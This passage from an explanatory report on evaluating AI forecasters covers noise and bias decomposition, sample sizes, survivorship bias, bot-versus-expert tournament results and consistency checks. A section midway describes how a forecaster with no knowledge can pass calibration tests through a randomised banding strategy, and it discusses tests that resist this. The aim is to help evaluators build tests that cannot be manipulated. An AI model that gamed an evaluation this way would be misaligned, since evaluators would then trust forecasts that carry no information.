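Its updates were also three to six times too large, and their correlation with the correct updates was only about 0.06. Dividing the correlation by the exaggeration gives a slope of roughly 0.01 to 0.02, so recalibration would shrink the updates almost to nothing. The problem with the updates was therefore missing knowledge. The low probability for trash hands is easier to fix, since an evaluator could raise it to match the deck. Newer models may do better at both, and evaluators could check with the same test without waiting for outcomes.

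### Bias, information and noise

Recalibration can't recover everything a forecaster loses by reacting to irrelevant evidence. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, explain the difference with a game in which somebody tosses a fair coin twice and forecasters give the probability of two heads. The base rate is 25%. A forecaster who sees the first toss should say 50% after heads and 0% after tails.

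Other forecasters in the paper make mistakes. One sees the first toss but believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time, which is bias. Another sees an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first one, which is noise. A third sees the first toss and an unrelated one, believes these are the two tosses that count, and forecasts 100% if both are heads and 0% otherwise. Their expected Brier scores can be calculated from the rules of the game.

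| What the forecaster relies on | Forecasts | Brier score | After ideal recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate only | 25% | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| First toss | 0% or 50% | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| First toss, with a 60% belief in heads | 0% or 60% | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| Unrelated toss | 0% or 50% | 0.250 | 0.188 |
| First toss and an unrelated toss | 0% or 100% | 0.250 | 0.167 |

The last two forecasters have the same Brier score, but only one of them has any information about the outcome. Recalibration reveals this, because the forecaster who saw the first toss then scores better than the base rate. It doesn't bring that forecaster's score back to 0.125, because the unrelated toss is still mixed into every forecast.

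If the same forecaster answered many times, with a new unrelated toss each time, averaging the answers would cancel out the errors. The average would be 50% when the first toss was heads and 0% when it was tails, and the Brier score would fall to 0.125.

#### How the model measures the three parts

The researchers extend this idea to real events with a statistical model:

1. It represents all the evidence for and against an event, including evidence that nobody has yet, as a single number, Z. The event happens if Z is above zero.
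2. Z follows a normal distribution with a variance of 1. The base rate sets its average, so a base rate of 20% gives an average of −0.84.
3. The forecaster's reading of the evidence is another normally distributed number, R.
4. Bias is the average of R minus the average of Z. Information is the covariance of R and Z, which measures how closely they move together. Noise is the variance of R minus that covariance.
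5. The forecaster turns R into a probability without realising that it contains bias or noise:

forecast = Φ(R ÷ √(1 − information))

Φ is the function that converts a position on the standard normal distribution into a probability. Step 5 is essential because a forecaster who knew about the noise and allowed for it would make the same kind of forecasts as someone with less information and no noise, so no analysis of the forecasts could tell the two apart.

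To compare two groups of forecasters, the researchers estimate the three quantities for each group and calculate how much each difference changes the expected Brier score. The effect of reducing noise depends on how much bias there is, so they change the quantities in all six orders and average the results.

*Noise* has an unusually wide meaning in this model. It includes any variation in the forecasts that doesn't follow the outcomes, even if the forecaster would repeat the same answer every time. The half-informed model's exaggeration therefore counts as noise. On the probability scale, as in the coin game, its forecasts have a variance of 0.03, half of it information and half noise. Recalibration would remove this noise, but averaging repeated answers would not.

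#### What made superforecasters better

Satopää and colleagues applied the model to a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Each year, the organisers named the top 2% of participants "superforecasters" and put them in teams together. Thirty days before 140 of the questions settled, the superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.08, compared with 0.19 for individuals without training or teams.

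Noise accounted for the largest part of the difference. Less noise lowered the untrained individuals' expected score by an estimated 23.5%, less bias by 15.0%, and more information by 8.1%. A training course that warned people about overconfidence and base-rate neglect also worked almost entirely by reducing noise, though its designers meant it to reduce bias.

These percentages are less exact than they look. Going by the published contributions, the statistical model predicted that the untrained individuals would score about 0.25, clearly worse than their actual 0.19. The superforecasters were also chosen for their earlier accuracy, so the comparison doesn't show what would turn an ordinary forecaster into one. But the result does show that one forecaster can be much more accurate than another without having much more information, so an evaluator who finds that one AI model beats another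 shouldn't assume that the better one has more information.

#### Similar scores from different mixtures

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues used the same method on language models in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (August 2026). They trained five copies of gpt-oss-120b on 7,076 questions about news events, giving each copy a different proper scoring rule as its reward. The five rules were the log, Brier and spherical scores and two rules from the beta family. Beta(2,8) gives most weight to errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) to errors near 50%.

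All five rules reward an honest probability but give different feedback during training. For each question, the model produced eight forecasts, and training reinforced those that scored above the group's average. If the event happened, raising a forecast from 1% to 2% improves the Brier score by 0.02, while raising it from 50% to 60% improves it by 0.09. Under the log score in natural units, the first change improves the score by 0.69 and the second by only 0.18. The log score therefore discourages very low forecasts of events that happen much more strongly than the Brier score does.

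The researchers tested the models on 965 other questions, asking each one five times. The last three columns show how much each change contributed to the improvement, as a percentage of the untrained model's Brier score as estimated with the statistical model. A negative number means the change made the score worse.

| Reward | Brier score | AUROC | Less bias | Less noise | More information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
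| None (untrained) | 0.186 | 0.725 | – | – | – |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.741 | 6.1 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.751 | 5.8 | 0.4 | 3.7 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.735 | 6.4 | −0.4 | 2.2 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.737 | 6.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.737 | 3.7 | −1.6 | 3.7 |

Reducing bias contributed the most in every row, so most of the improvement came from getting the overall level of the forecasts right. The models trained on the log and Brier scores were almost equally accurate, but the log version gained more from reducing noise and the Brier version gained more from information.

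Most of these results come from a single training run per rule. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier versions three times each, the Brier version again had more information and more noise. Both versions had an average AUROC of 0.740. This is consistent with the Brier version having more information, because noise disrupts the ranking and can hide the extra information.

Averaging should help uncover that knowledge, and there is some sign that it does. In the original runs, taking the median of five answers raised the Brier version's AUROC from 0.751 to 0.771 and the log version's from 0.741 to 0.752. It also improved the untrained model's Brier score from 0.186 to 0.179, without adding any information. But all these figures come from one base model and one set of questions, and the differences between the reward rules are small, so they don't establish which rule would work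 best elsewhere.

#### Finding out which kind of noise a model has

An evaluator can separate random variation from consistent exaggeration by asking a model the same question several times. Murphy gives the example of whether the website WorldAtlas would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. Five runs of BLF found different pages, and their forecasts averaged 57% with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. One run found that the site used fixed map images that take a long time to update, and forecast 28%. The name did not appear by the deadline.

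In that case the average was worse than the best run, but nobody could have picked the best run in advance. Murphy shows that the Brier score of an average forecast is never worse than the average of the separate scores, and is better whenever the forecasts differ. He also reduced the variation directly by having the model keep a structured summary of its evidence and current probability. For Gemini-3.1-Pro, this cut the typical standard deviation on market questions from 9.4 points to 3.0, and the index on those questions rose by 5.3. For GPT-5.4, the variation rose slightly and the index didn't improve. The summary may also have helped Gemini write better searches, so steadier answers may not explain the whole gain.

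### Matching the remedy to the pattern

Several of these patterns can occur together. When they do, the evaluator should average repeated answers before recalibrating, because averaging changes how extreme the forecasts are. The evaluator should then compare the recalibrated model with the baseline on questions not used in the fitting.

| Pattern | Likely diagnosis | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC near 0.5, and no gain over a constant base rate after recalibration | No useful knowledge detected | Use the base rate, or give the model better sources |
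| AUROC well above 0.5, a poor score as stated, and a good one after recalibration | Knowledge stated with the wrong numbers | Keep the recalibration rule and check it on new questions |
| Forecasts too high or too low by a similar amount in log-odds throughout | Bias, or a base rate that differs from the one the model assumes | Shift the forecasts (b), or state the base rate and check that the ranking survives |
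| Platt scaling gives an a below 1 | Exaggerated forecasts | Shrink the forecasts with the fitted a and b |
| Platt scaling gives an a above 1 | Hedging | Extremize by the fitted amount |
| Repeated answers to the same question differ widely | Random noise | Average several answers |
| Forecasts too high for some sources and too low for others | Different base rates or habits by source | Fit an offset for each source, with a penalty on large offsets |
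| Good calibration but an AUROC near 0.5 on a new subject | Knowledge that does not extend to that subject | Use the base rate there until the model shows discrimination |

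## How much a good record proves

A model with no private knowledge sometimes beats the base rate by luck, and an informed model sometimes loses to it. Luck matters less with more questions, and an evaluator can calculate in advance how many questions a test needs.

### How many questions a test needs

The model's gain on each question is the baseline's squared error minus the model's squared error. In the informed case, the gain can take four values.

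| Forecast | Gain if the event happens | Gain if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.39 | −0.21 |
| 10% | −0.17 | +0.03 |

The gains average 0.03, but their standard deviation is about 0.16, so a few questions reveal very little. The number of independent questions the test needs is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ mean gain)²

The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so a model exactly as accurate as the baseline would appear significantly better or worse 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test has an 80% chance of detecting a gain of the assumed size. In the informed case, the formula gives a sample size of about 230 questions.

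Testing smaller departures takes far more questions. If the model moved only a third as far from the base rate, to 30% and about 17%, and those forecasts were right, the mean gain would be a ninth as large. The standard deviation would fall only to about a third of its size, so the test would need about 1,800 questions.

The slope test needs fewer questions than a comparison of scores.

| Case | Questions to show a difference in Brier score | Questions to show a slope above zero |
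|---|---|---|
| Informed | 230 | 55 |
| Informed, with departures a third as large | 1,800 | 450 |
| Half-informed | No number is enough | 210 |
| Uninformed | 180 (to show that the model is worse) | There is no slope to find |

A model needs a slope above one half to beat the baseline. In the informed case, comparing scores therefore requires distinguishing a slope of 1 from 0.5, while the slope test only has to distinguish 1 from 0. That difference is twice as large, so the slope test needs about a quarter as many questions. In the half-informed case, the expected gain is exactly zero, so a longer record only makes the tie more certain. On 230 questions, that model would still finish ahead by 0.01 or more by chance about one time in six.

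Small tests also exaggerate the gains they detect. With 55 questions, the comparison of scores would detect the informed model's advantage only about 28% of the time. The measured gain would have to be at least 0.043 to be significant, but the true gain is 0.03, so anyone who saw only the significant results would overestimate the gain by at least 40%.

The chance that a model with a significant result is really better than the baseline depends partly on how common better models are, so it is not necessarily 95%. To calculate it, an evaluator also needs an estimate of how common they are. Suppose an evaluator tests 100 models, of which 10 are informed and 90 only match the baseline. With 230 questions each, about eight informed models and two others will appear significantly better, and a model that passes has a 78% chance of being informed. With 55 questions each, about three informed models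 and two others will pass, and the chance falls to about 55%.

### Rare events and related questions

Suppose the base rate is 1% instead of 20%, but the model has evidence of the same strength as in the informed case, with likelihood ratios of 4 and 0.44. Its forecasts are then 3.9% and 0.45%, and comparing the scores takes about 6,300 questions. Those questions contain about 63 events, not many more than the 46 among the original 230. The number of events therefore matters more than the number of questions. At a base rate of 1%, a test with 1,000 questions about bank failures would contain only about ten failures.

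The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. If they come in groups of m, and the gains within a group have a correlation of ρ, the effective number of questions is roughly:

effective n = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If 1,000 questions come in groups of ten, each group about a single election, a correlation of 0.3 within groups reduces them to the equivalent of about 270 independent questions, which is barely enough to detect the informed model's gain. A correlation of 0.5 reduces them to about 180, which is too few.

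Evaluators rarely know ρ, but they can estimate the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing whole groups at random from the record and recalculating the gain each time. Deciding what counts as a group is hard, because one recession can affect questions about jobs, share prices and elections. If the whole record comes from one unusual year, resampling won't show how the model would do in another.

### Many attempts and visible winners

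An evaluator who runs a 5% test once is unlikely to make a false discovery, but the risk grows with the number of models tested. If 20 models only match the baseline, there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear significantly better. With 100 models, the chance is 92%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 100 tests, this raises the number of questions needed from 230 to about 550, a modest increase for ruling out most models that were just lucky. After a milder correction, none of the 527 entries that Dominus tested was significantly better than the market price.

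The count of tests should include everything the evaluator tried. Ten prompts, five baselines and four subsets of the questions make 200 tests, even if the final report mentions only one.

Another solution is to choose the winners on one set of questions and test them on another. Metaculus does this in FutureEval, a series of tournaments for AI forecasting systems, or bots. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, Metaculus ranked the spring 2026 bots on questions that only bots had answered, then compared the top ten with professional forecasters on 99 other questions. If it had used the same questions for both, the luck that got some bots into the top ten would also have made them look good against the professionals.

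Correction is much harder when nobody knows how many attempts failed. Scott Alexander's July 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a startup founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another founder told Alexander that his company was beating the stock market by 25%. Such stories overrepresent success because people whose systems lost money have no gains to report, a problem known as survivorship bias.

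If only one person had tried, the Kalshi result would still be very hard to explain as luck. When prices are right, betting doesn't change a gambler's expected wealth. If more than one in 57,000 gamblers turned $35 into $2 million, the average gambler would end up with more than $35, so the chance of doing it by luck is at most one in 57,000. This limit holds for any betting strategy, as long as the gambler doesn't borrow or add money.

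Winnings are also directly linked to the log score. Suppose a gambler splits their money between "yes" and "no" in proportion to their own probabilities. The money is then multiplied by f/b if the event happens and by (1 − f)/(1 − b) if it doesn't, where f is the gambler's probability of "yes" and b is its price. Each bit of advantage in total log score doubles the money. Turning $35 into $2 million takes almost 16 doublings, or typically about 130 successive bets with the informed model's advantage of 0.12 bits per question.

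But if a million people had each gambled $35 at fair prices until they lost it or reached $2 million, about 17 would have reached $2 million. To rule out luck, an evaluator would need the complete list of bets, including any from accounts that failed. Luck would be a far worse explanation if the money came from thousands of small bets than if it came from 16 all-or-nothing ones. Even a record that reflects real skill may not predict future profits. The founder told Alexander that his AI had already taken most of the easy money on Kalshi and that similar systems were starting to compete with it.

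The stock market result is weaker evidence, and Alexander allows that it could be luck. Suppose the yearly return of a portfolio like this varies by luck alone, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The best of 20 such portfolios, all picked without skill, would on average finish the year about 28 points ahead.

How a forecaster does after being selected for its good record is more informative. Preseen, the company behind the Kalshi story, entered a bot in the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, which had about fifty questions, and it came third. By early July the bot was around 40th in the summer contest. Forecasters who finish near the top of a short contest usually have some luck as well as skill, so most of them do worse in the next one.

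Rankings also depend on who else took part. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of the evidence from Metaculus, reports that a bot using Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd out of 1,130 people in the spring cup, in the top 3%. It was also 33rd among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, which is in the bottom half of that group.

### How AI compares with expert forecasters

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), the most recent direct comparison, reports that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the top ten bots by an average of 0.26 points per question. For a question that settles "yes", the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability to the professionals'.

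| Tournament | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In the second quarter of 2025, the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. By summer 2026, the gap was about 0.3%. The p-value was 0.935, so two equally accurate teams would produce a gap at least this large 93.5% of the time.

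The p-value of 0.935 implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the bots could plausibly be anywhere from 6.5 points worse to 6 points better. It doesn't mean there is a 93.5% chance the teams are equal. On the same scale, the informed model's advantage over its base rate is 8.3 points. Given the tournament result, a gap that large between the teams is unlikely, but one half as large is plausible. If the true gap is 0.26 points, detecting it reliably would take more than 1,000 times as many questions.

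The result also applies to a team of bots, not to each bot in it. When Wilson ranked the forecasters individually, four of the ten professionals beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, so the near-tie depends on choosing well which bots to combine.

ForecastBench's results are similar, though its evidence about the humans is weaker. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. The test didn't detect a difference, but a small test is more likely than a large one to miss one that exists. Showing parity would require a confidence interval narrow enough to exclude any gap that matters in practice.

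The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the superforecasters and the newest systems answered different questions. It adjusts statistically for the difference in difficulty and acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that ForecastBench compares improving AI systems with a fixed human score. It also says that the superforecasters mostly worked alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although they normally rely on discussion and updating. Both objections are reasonable and suggest that the benchmark may underestimate what a team of superforecasters can do.

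The Metaculus results weaken the objection, however. In the spring tournament, the professionals had three days per question and could see and discuss each other's forecasts, yet they finished only 1.25 points ahead (95% interval from 4.87 ahead to 2.37 behind). Neither of the two 2026 tournaments shows professionals leading "by a large margin", as they did in the earlier Metaculus tournaments that Good Judgment cites. Good Judgment's concern about question choice still stands, because the Metaculus questions settled within months and clients often ask about events that are further off or harder to define.

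Good Judgment also points to its superforecasters' record on US interest rates. In September 2025, they gave a rate cut a 100% chance while the market's figure was in the low 90s, and the cut happened. If the market's figure was 92%, the outcome favours the superforecasters over the market by a likelihood ratio of only 1.09. They would need 36 such successes in a row to reach a ratio of 20, and a single failure would make their log score infinitely bad.

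The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but no results appear to have come out by early December. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions, still citing the institute's July post. De Neufville (2026) is more cautious in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, describing recent contests as closer to exhibitions than to strict head-to-head tests. He works with Preseen, so his caution runs against his own interest.

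### What parity implies about a single disagreement

Suppose superforecasters give an event a 20% chance and an equally accurate model gives it 50%. Equal Brier scores mean a slope of one half, so the best estimate from the overall record is 35%, halfway between the two forecasts, though the scores don't show who is right. If the model is usually right in disagreements about economic statistics and the superforecasters are usually right in disagreements about elections, the evaluator needs a separate slope for each subject.

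Humans and AI systems can also make the same mistake. According to Alexander, in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. AI did solve one. Events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, so this alone doesn't show that the forecast was bad. But Alexander describes it as part of a pattern in which both have underestimated AI progress every year. A model that disagreed sharply with the experts on this subject might have been right, even if its overall record was no better than theirs.

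### How to pass a test without knowing anything

The calculations so far assume that a good score comes from either knowledge or luck. A forecaster might also choose its forecasts to pass the test. Foster and Vohra's 1998 result implies that it can become calibrated without any knowledge, whatever the outcomes are.

The forecaster has to choose partly at random. Otherwise an opponent who knew the forecasting rule could make the event happen whenever the forecast was below 50% and prevent it whenever the forecast was higher. A simple method, which Foster published in 1999, avoids this:

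1. Divide the range from 0% to 100% into ten bands, and always forecast the middle of a band, such as 5% or 15%.
2. For each band, keep track of how often events happened after a forecast in that band. If some band's frequency lies inside it, or the band is still unused, forecast its middle.
3. If there is no such band, find two neighbouring bands where events have happened too often for the lower band and too rarely for the upper one. Such a pair must exist, because the frequency can't be too low for the bottom band or too high for the top one.
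4. Choose between the two at random, favouring the band with the smaller accumulated error.

If the event then happens, it increases the lower band's error or reduces the upper band's error, and if it doesn't happen, the effects are reversed. With the right odds in step 4, these effects cancel on average, so the errors grow much more slowly than the number of forecasts. In the long run, the frequency in every band the forecaster uses regularly falls inside the band or very close to it.

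If a train is late on a random 20% of mornings, this forecaster would eventually give a 15% or 25% chance of lateness almost every day. Its forecasts would be calibrated to within its ten-point bands but would not help predict which mornings the train will be late.

Calibration is not the only test with this weakness. Sandroni's 2003 theorem covers every test of a single forecaster that gives its verdict after a fixed number of outcomes and would probably pass someone who knew the true probabilities. Suppose such a person would always have at least a 95% chance of passing. The argument goes as follows:

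1. Imagine a game between a forecaster and nature. The forecaster picks a theory, which gives a probability for each event after every possible history of outcomes. Nature picks the sequence of outcomes. The forecaster wins if the theory passes the test.
2. Suppose nature picks the sequence at random and the forecaster knows the probabilities nature is using. The forecaster can submit those probabilities as the theory. They are true, so they pass with at least 95% probability.
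3. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to every random strategy nature could use, as long as the forecaster knows what it is.
4. John von Neumann's minimax theorem covers games like this, in which one side's win is the other's loss. It shows that a player who can randomise doesn't need to know the opponent's strategy in advance. (There are infinitely many theories, but a finite list can approximate them as closely as the proof requires.)
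5. There must therefore be a single random way of choosing theories that passes with about 95% probability against every strategy nature could use, including every fixed sequence of outcomes. The forecaster can use it without knowing anything.

Penalties for failure don't solve the problem. Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A nonmanipulable test*, imagine a tester who pays an expert for a theory and fines the expert if the theory fails. If the payment is 1, the fine is 10 and an ignorant expert fails 5% of the time, the expert gains 0.5 on average by accepting. A fine large enough to deter this expert would also deter an informed one with the same 5% chance of failing through bad luck.

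The theorem proves that such a strategy exists, but not that anyone can find it. Even 230 yes-or-no questions have more possible sequences of outcomes than a computer could list. Lance Fortnow and Vohra showed in 2009 that, for some tests, an ignorant forecaster would have to solve very hard computational problems to pass. An ignorant forecaster can still pass a calibration test, since the ten-band method takes almost no computing.

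### Tests an ignorant forecaster cannot pass

Researchers have found several tests that avoid Sandroni's theorem by changing its assumptions. Olszewski and Sandroni constructed one that uses an unlimited sequence of outcomes and the expert's whole theory, including what it would have predicted if earlier events had gone differently. Every random strategy fails this test on some sequences. But they note that for any finite list of ways the world might work, an ignorant expert can still make failure unlikely in all of them, so the test offers little practical protection.

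Restricting the theories is more practical. *Testing Theories with Learnable and Predictive Representations* (Al-Najjar, Sandroni and colleagues, 2010) describes a test in which experts must name a date by which they will have learned enough to predict future frequencies precisely. An expert who knows the true process passes, and an ignorant one can't manipulate the test. An evaluator could similarly require a forecaster to commit in advance to a claim such as "half of these 250 events will happen".

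The most useful way to compare a model with a baseline is to test them against each other as forecasters. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) shows that a test can identify which of two experts is informed, and explains why having a rival changes the result.

The running example shows the reason. Suppose nature gives each event a 50% chance with probability one quarter and a 10% chance otherwise. A forecaster who can't tell the two types apart can say 20% every time, because that is the average chance across events. When this forecaster is judged alone, no test of outcomes that passes true theories can reject the forecast, because it would be correct in a world where every event had a 20% chance. But the constant 20% is plainly worse than the forecasts of a rival who knows which events have a 50% chance. Against such a rival, the argument in step 2 no longer works,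 because submitting nature's average probabilities isn't enough to match someone who knows more.

Their test compares the probabilities that the two experts gave to the actual outcomes. If a model gives an event probability f and a baseline gives it b, the evaluator multiplies together f/b for each event that happened and (1 − f)/(1 − b) for each one that didn't. The product is the likelihood ratio for the whole record, which is also the factor by which the gambler's money grew in the Kalshi example. If the baseline gives the true probabilities, the chance that this ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. This limit holds even if the evaluator checks after every question and stops as soon as the ratio reaches 20, which would invalidate an ordinary significance test. In the informed case, the model has an 80% chance of reaching 20 with about 70 questions.

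Feinberg and Stewart's *Testing Multiple Forecasters* (2008) obtained a similar result with cross-calibration, which checks the outcomes for each combination of the experts' forecasts. They proved that an expert who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass in the long run, whatever the others do. Whatever strategy an ignorant expert uses beside an informed one, the ignorant expert will fail except in a set of possible worlds that is small in a technical sense.

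These guarantees require at least one of the experts to be informed, and the results are weaker when neither is. Feinberg and Stewart found that a stricter version of their test stops two ignorant experts from both passing, except on a small set of sequences, but it also fails some informed experts. According to the abstract of *Testing Multiple Forecasters*, ignorant experts can jointly manipulate the tests if they can state exact probabilities instead of ranges.

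### What this means for a comparison with a base rate

A base rate rarely reflects everything that can be known about a question, so a model can beat it without having found the true probabilities. The likelihood ratio can mislead when both forecasters are wrong, as in the half-informed case. Over 1,000 questions, the model and the constant 20% forecast have almost the same expected log score, but luck typically moves the difference between their totals by about 19 bits in either direction. The ratio will favour the model by more than 20 to 1 about 44% of the time and the baseline by more than 20 to 1 about 38% of the time. Either result correctly rejects the loser, but doesn't show that the winner is right.

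The evaluator can also score the blend (35% and 15%) as a third forecaster, provided it was fixed on earlier questions. Its expected lead over both the model and the baseline is about 30 bits. Such a lead would show that the model has information and that its departures from the base rate are too large.

Requiring a model to beat the base rate also avoids Sandroni's theorem, because it drops the assumption that a forecaster who knows the true probabilities will pass. If every event really has a 20% chance, a forecaster who says so ties with the baseline and fails. An evaluator looking for private knowledge can accept this, because such a forecaster has nothing to add. Stewart (2009), in *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing*, accepted a similar limitation. His tester starts with her own prior beliefs and compares the expert's predictions with those she gets by updating these beliefs. According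 to her prior, the test has a high probability of separating informed experts from ignorant ones, but it rejects informed experts when she quickly learns the true probabilities herself.

Stewart's tester updates as outcomes arrive, but a historical base rate stays fixed. If the true rate has risen from 20% to 30%, a forecaster who only keeps a running count of outcomes will beat the old rate by almost 40 bits over 1,000 questions, which is an enormous likelihood ratio. When outcomes arrive during the test, the evaluator should add a second baseline that starts at the historical rate and updates in the same way.

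## Judging a forecaster that knows more than its evaluators

Scoring forecasts on settled questions takes no expertise in the subject. Someone who barely knows the rules of chess can count the games a strong program wins, even if they can't judge its moves. Similarly, an evaluator who can't follow a model's reasoning about drug trials can wait for 1,000 results and calculate its Brier score. If the model clearly beats a good baseline on live questions, it has private knowledge, even if nobody can explain what it knows.

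Scoring a forecast against its outcome doesn't help when the outcome comes too late or not at all. Nobody can score a forecast about 2036 until 2036. A forecast of what would happen if a government banned a chemical can't be scored if the chemical stays legal. An engineer may have to choose now whether to strengthen a dam that might fail within ten years. In these cases, evaluators need indirect evidence about the forecast.

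### Checking whether forecasts fit together

A model's forecasts can contradict each other, and an evaluator can notice this without knowing anything about the subject. Suppose a model gives event A a 30% chance, gives event B a 50% chance if A happens, and gives both together a 25% chance. The chance of both should be 0.30 × 0.50, or 15%, so at least one of the three forecasts is wrong.

A bettor who could trade at those prices would make a certain profit. The bettor sells a ticket for 25 cents that pays $1 if both events happen. The bettor then spends 15 of those cents on a bet that pays 50 cents if A happens, and commits in advance to betting that 50 cents on B at the 50% price. If both events happen, the bet on B pays the $1 owed on the ticket. If they don't, the bettor owes nothing, so the bettor keeps the remaining 10 cents either way.

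Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed using such contradictions to test models that people can't otherwise judge. They point out that a contradiction doesn't show which answer is wrong. In the example, 25% may be too high, but raising the chance of A to 50%, or the chance of B given A to 83%, would also remove the contradiction.

A strong forecaster can still contradict itself. The researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. Rotating or mirroring a chessboard with no pawns doesn't change who is winning, provided castling is impossible. But it changed Leela's evaluation by more than 0.25, on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), in 0.6% of 200,000 such positions. Even a beginner who would lose every game to Leela could use one of these cases to prove that it had misjudged at least one of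 the two positions.

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) applied ten consistency rules to forecasts and measured each violation by the profit a bettor could guarantee against a market maker whose prices follow the log score. Forecasts of 50% for an event and 60% for its opposite allow a profit of 0.01. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss the required total of 100% by ten points, but allow a profit of 0.057, because small errors matter more near 0% and 100%.

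Among the 2024 models in the study, the rule from the example above was a good guide to accuracy. On questions from forecasting sites, violations of it had a correlation of 0.92 with the Brier score. Other rules were much worse guides. On questions written from news articles, forecasters that broke the rule about opposites more tended to have slightly better Brier scores (a correlation of −0.36). The study compared only a small number of forecasters, and better models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate.

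A forecaster can pass the checks without any private knowledge. Paleka and colleagues note that answering 50% to everything satisfies several of the rules. A forecaster who takes every number from one table of past cases satisfies them all. If A happened in 300 of 1,000 cases and B also happened in 150 of those 300, the forecasts will be 30% for A, 50% for B given A, and 15% for both.

Removing contradictions from forecasts doesn't make them much more accurate. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT-5.1 forecaster with search on ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026. The probabilities it gave for an event and its opposite typically added up to about 22 points more or less than 100%. Adjusting the forecasts just enough to satisfy every logical rule improved the Brier score by only 2.8%. Averaging ten runs on the same question improved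 it by 6.6%, so noise was probably a larger problem than faulty logic.

Newer models do better on simple consistency checks. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) asked seven models for the probability of an event, then for the numbers needed to calculate it another way. For example, a model might first estimate the chance that a claim is true, then estimate how likely its source is to be careful and how likely the claim is to be true if the source is careful and if it isn't. The two results differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Other models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5, had larger gaps that persisted when Potash reworded the questions.

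These were small puzzles with known answers, so Potash could check which forecasts were wrong. In every model, errors tended to be larger when the direct and calculated answers were further apart. Part of this is automatic, because two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. The less accurate answer was usually the direct one for Gemini and the calculated one for Haiku. An evaluator who finds a contradiction should therefore trust both forecasts less, without assuming that the calculated one is better.

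Using several rules also helps. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), forecasting training reduced a small Qwen model's violations of the rule for "A and B" by 75% but increased its violations of the rule for opposites by 46%.

### Watching how forecasts change

A rational forecaster can't expect its own forecast to rise on average. If it gives an event 20% today and expects to give it 30% next week on average, it should say 30% now. Statisticians call a sequence with no expected rise or fall a martingale.

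For example, a forecaster whose current forecast is 20% might expect news that has a 25% chance of raising it to 50% and a 75% chance of lowering it to 10%, so the average is still 20%.

The size of the revisions also has to be right. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, measure the uncertainty of a forecast p as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero once the outcome is known. They show that for a rational forecaster:

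expected sum of squared revisions = expected fall in uncertainty

To see why, let p be today's forecast and q the next one. Because q equals p on average, the expected value of (q − p)² is the average of q², minus p². The expected fall in uncertainty is p(1 − p) minus the average of q(1 − q), which simplifies to the same expression.

If a forecast starts at 20% and ends at 0% or 100% when the outcome is known, its squared revisions should therefore add up to 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 on average. In the example, the news contributes 0.25 × 0.3² + 0.75 × 0.1² = 0.03 of this, and the outcome contributes the other 0.13.

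The last revision, from the final forecast to 0% or 100%, is the error that the Brier score squares. The test can therefore separate the three cases in the running example, but only once the outcomes are known. Suppose the model starts at 20% on all 1,000 questions before moving to 50% or 10%.

| Case | First revision | Final revision | Total | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
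| Half-informed | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Uninformed | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.16 |

Before the outcomes, all three cases show squared revisions of 0.03 and a fall in stated uncertainty of 0.03, so all three pass.

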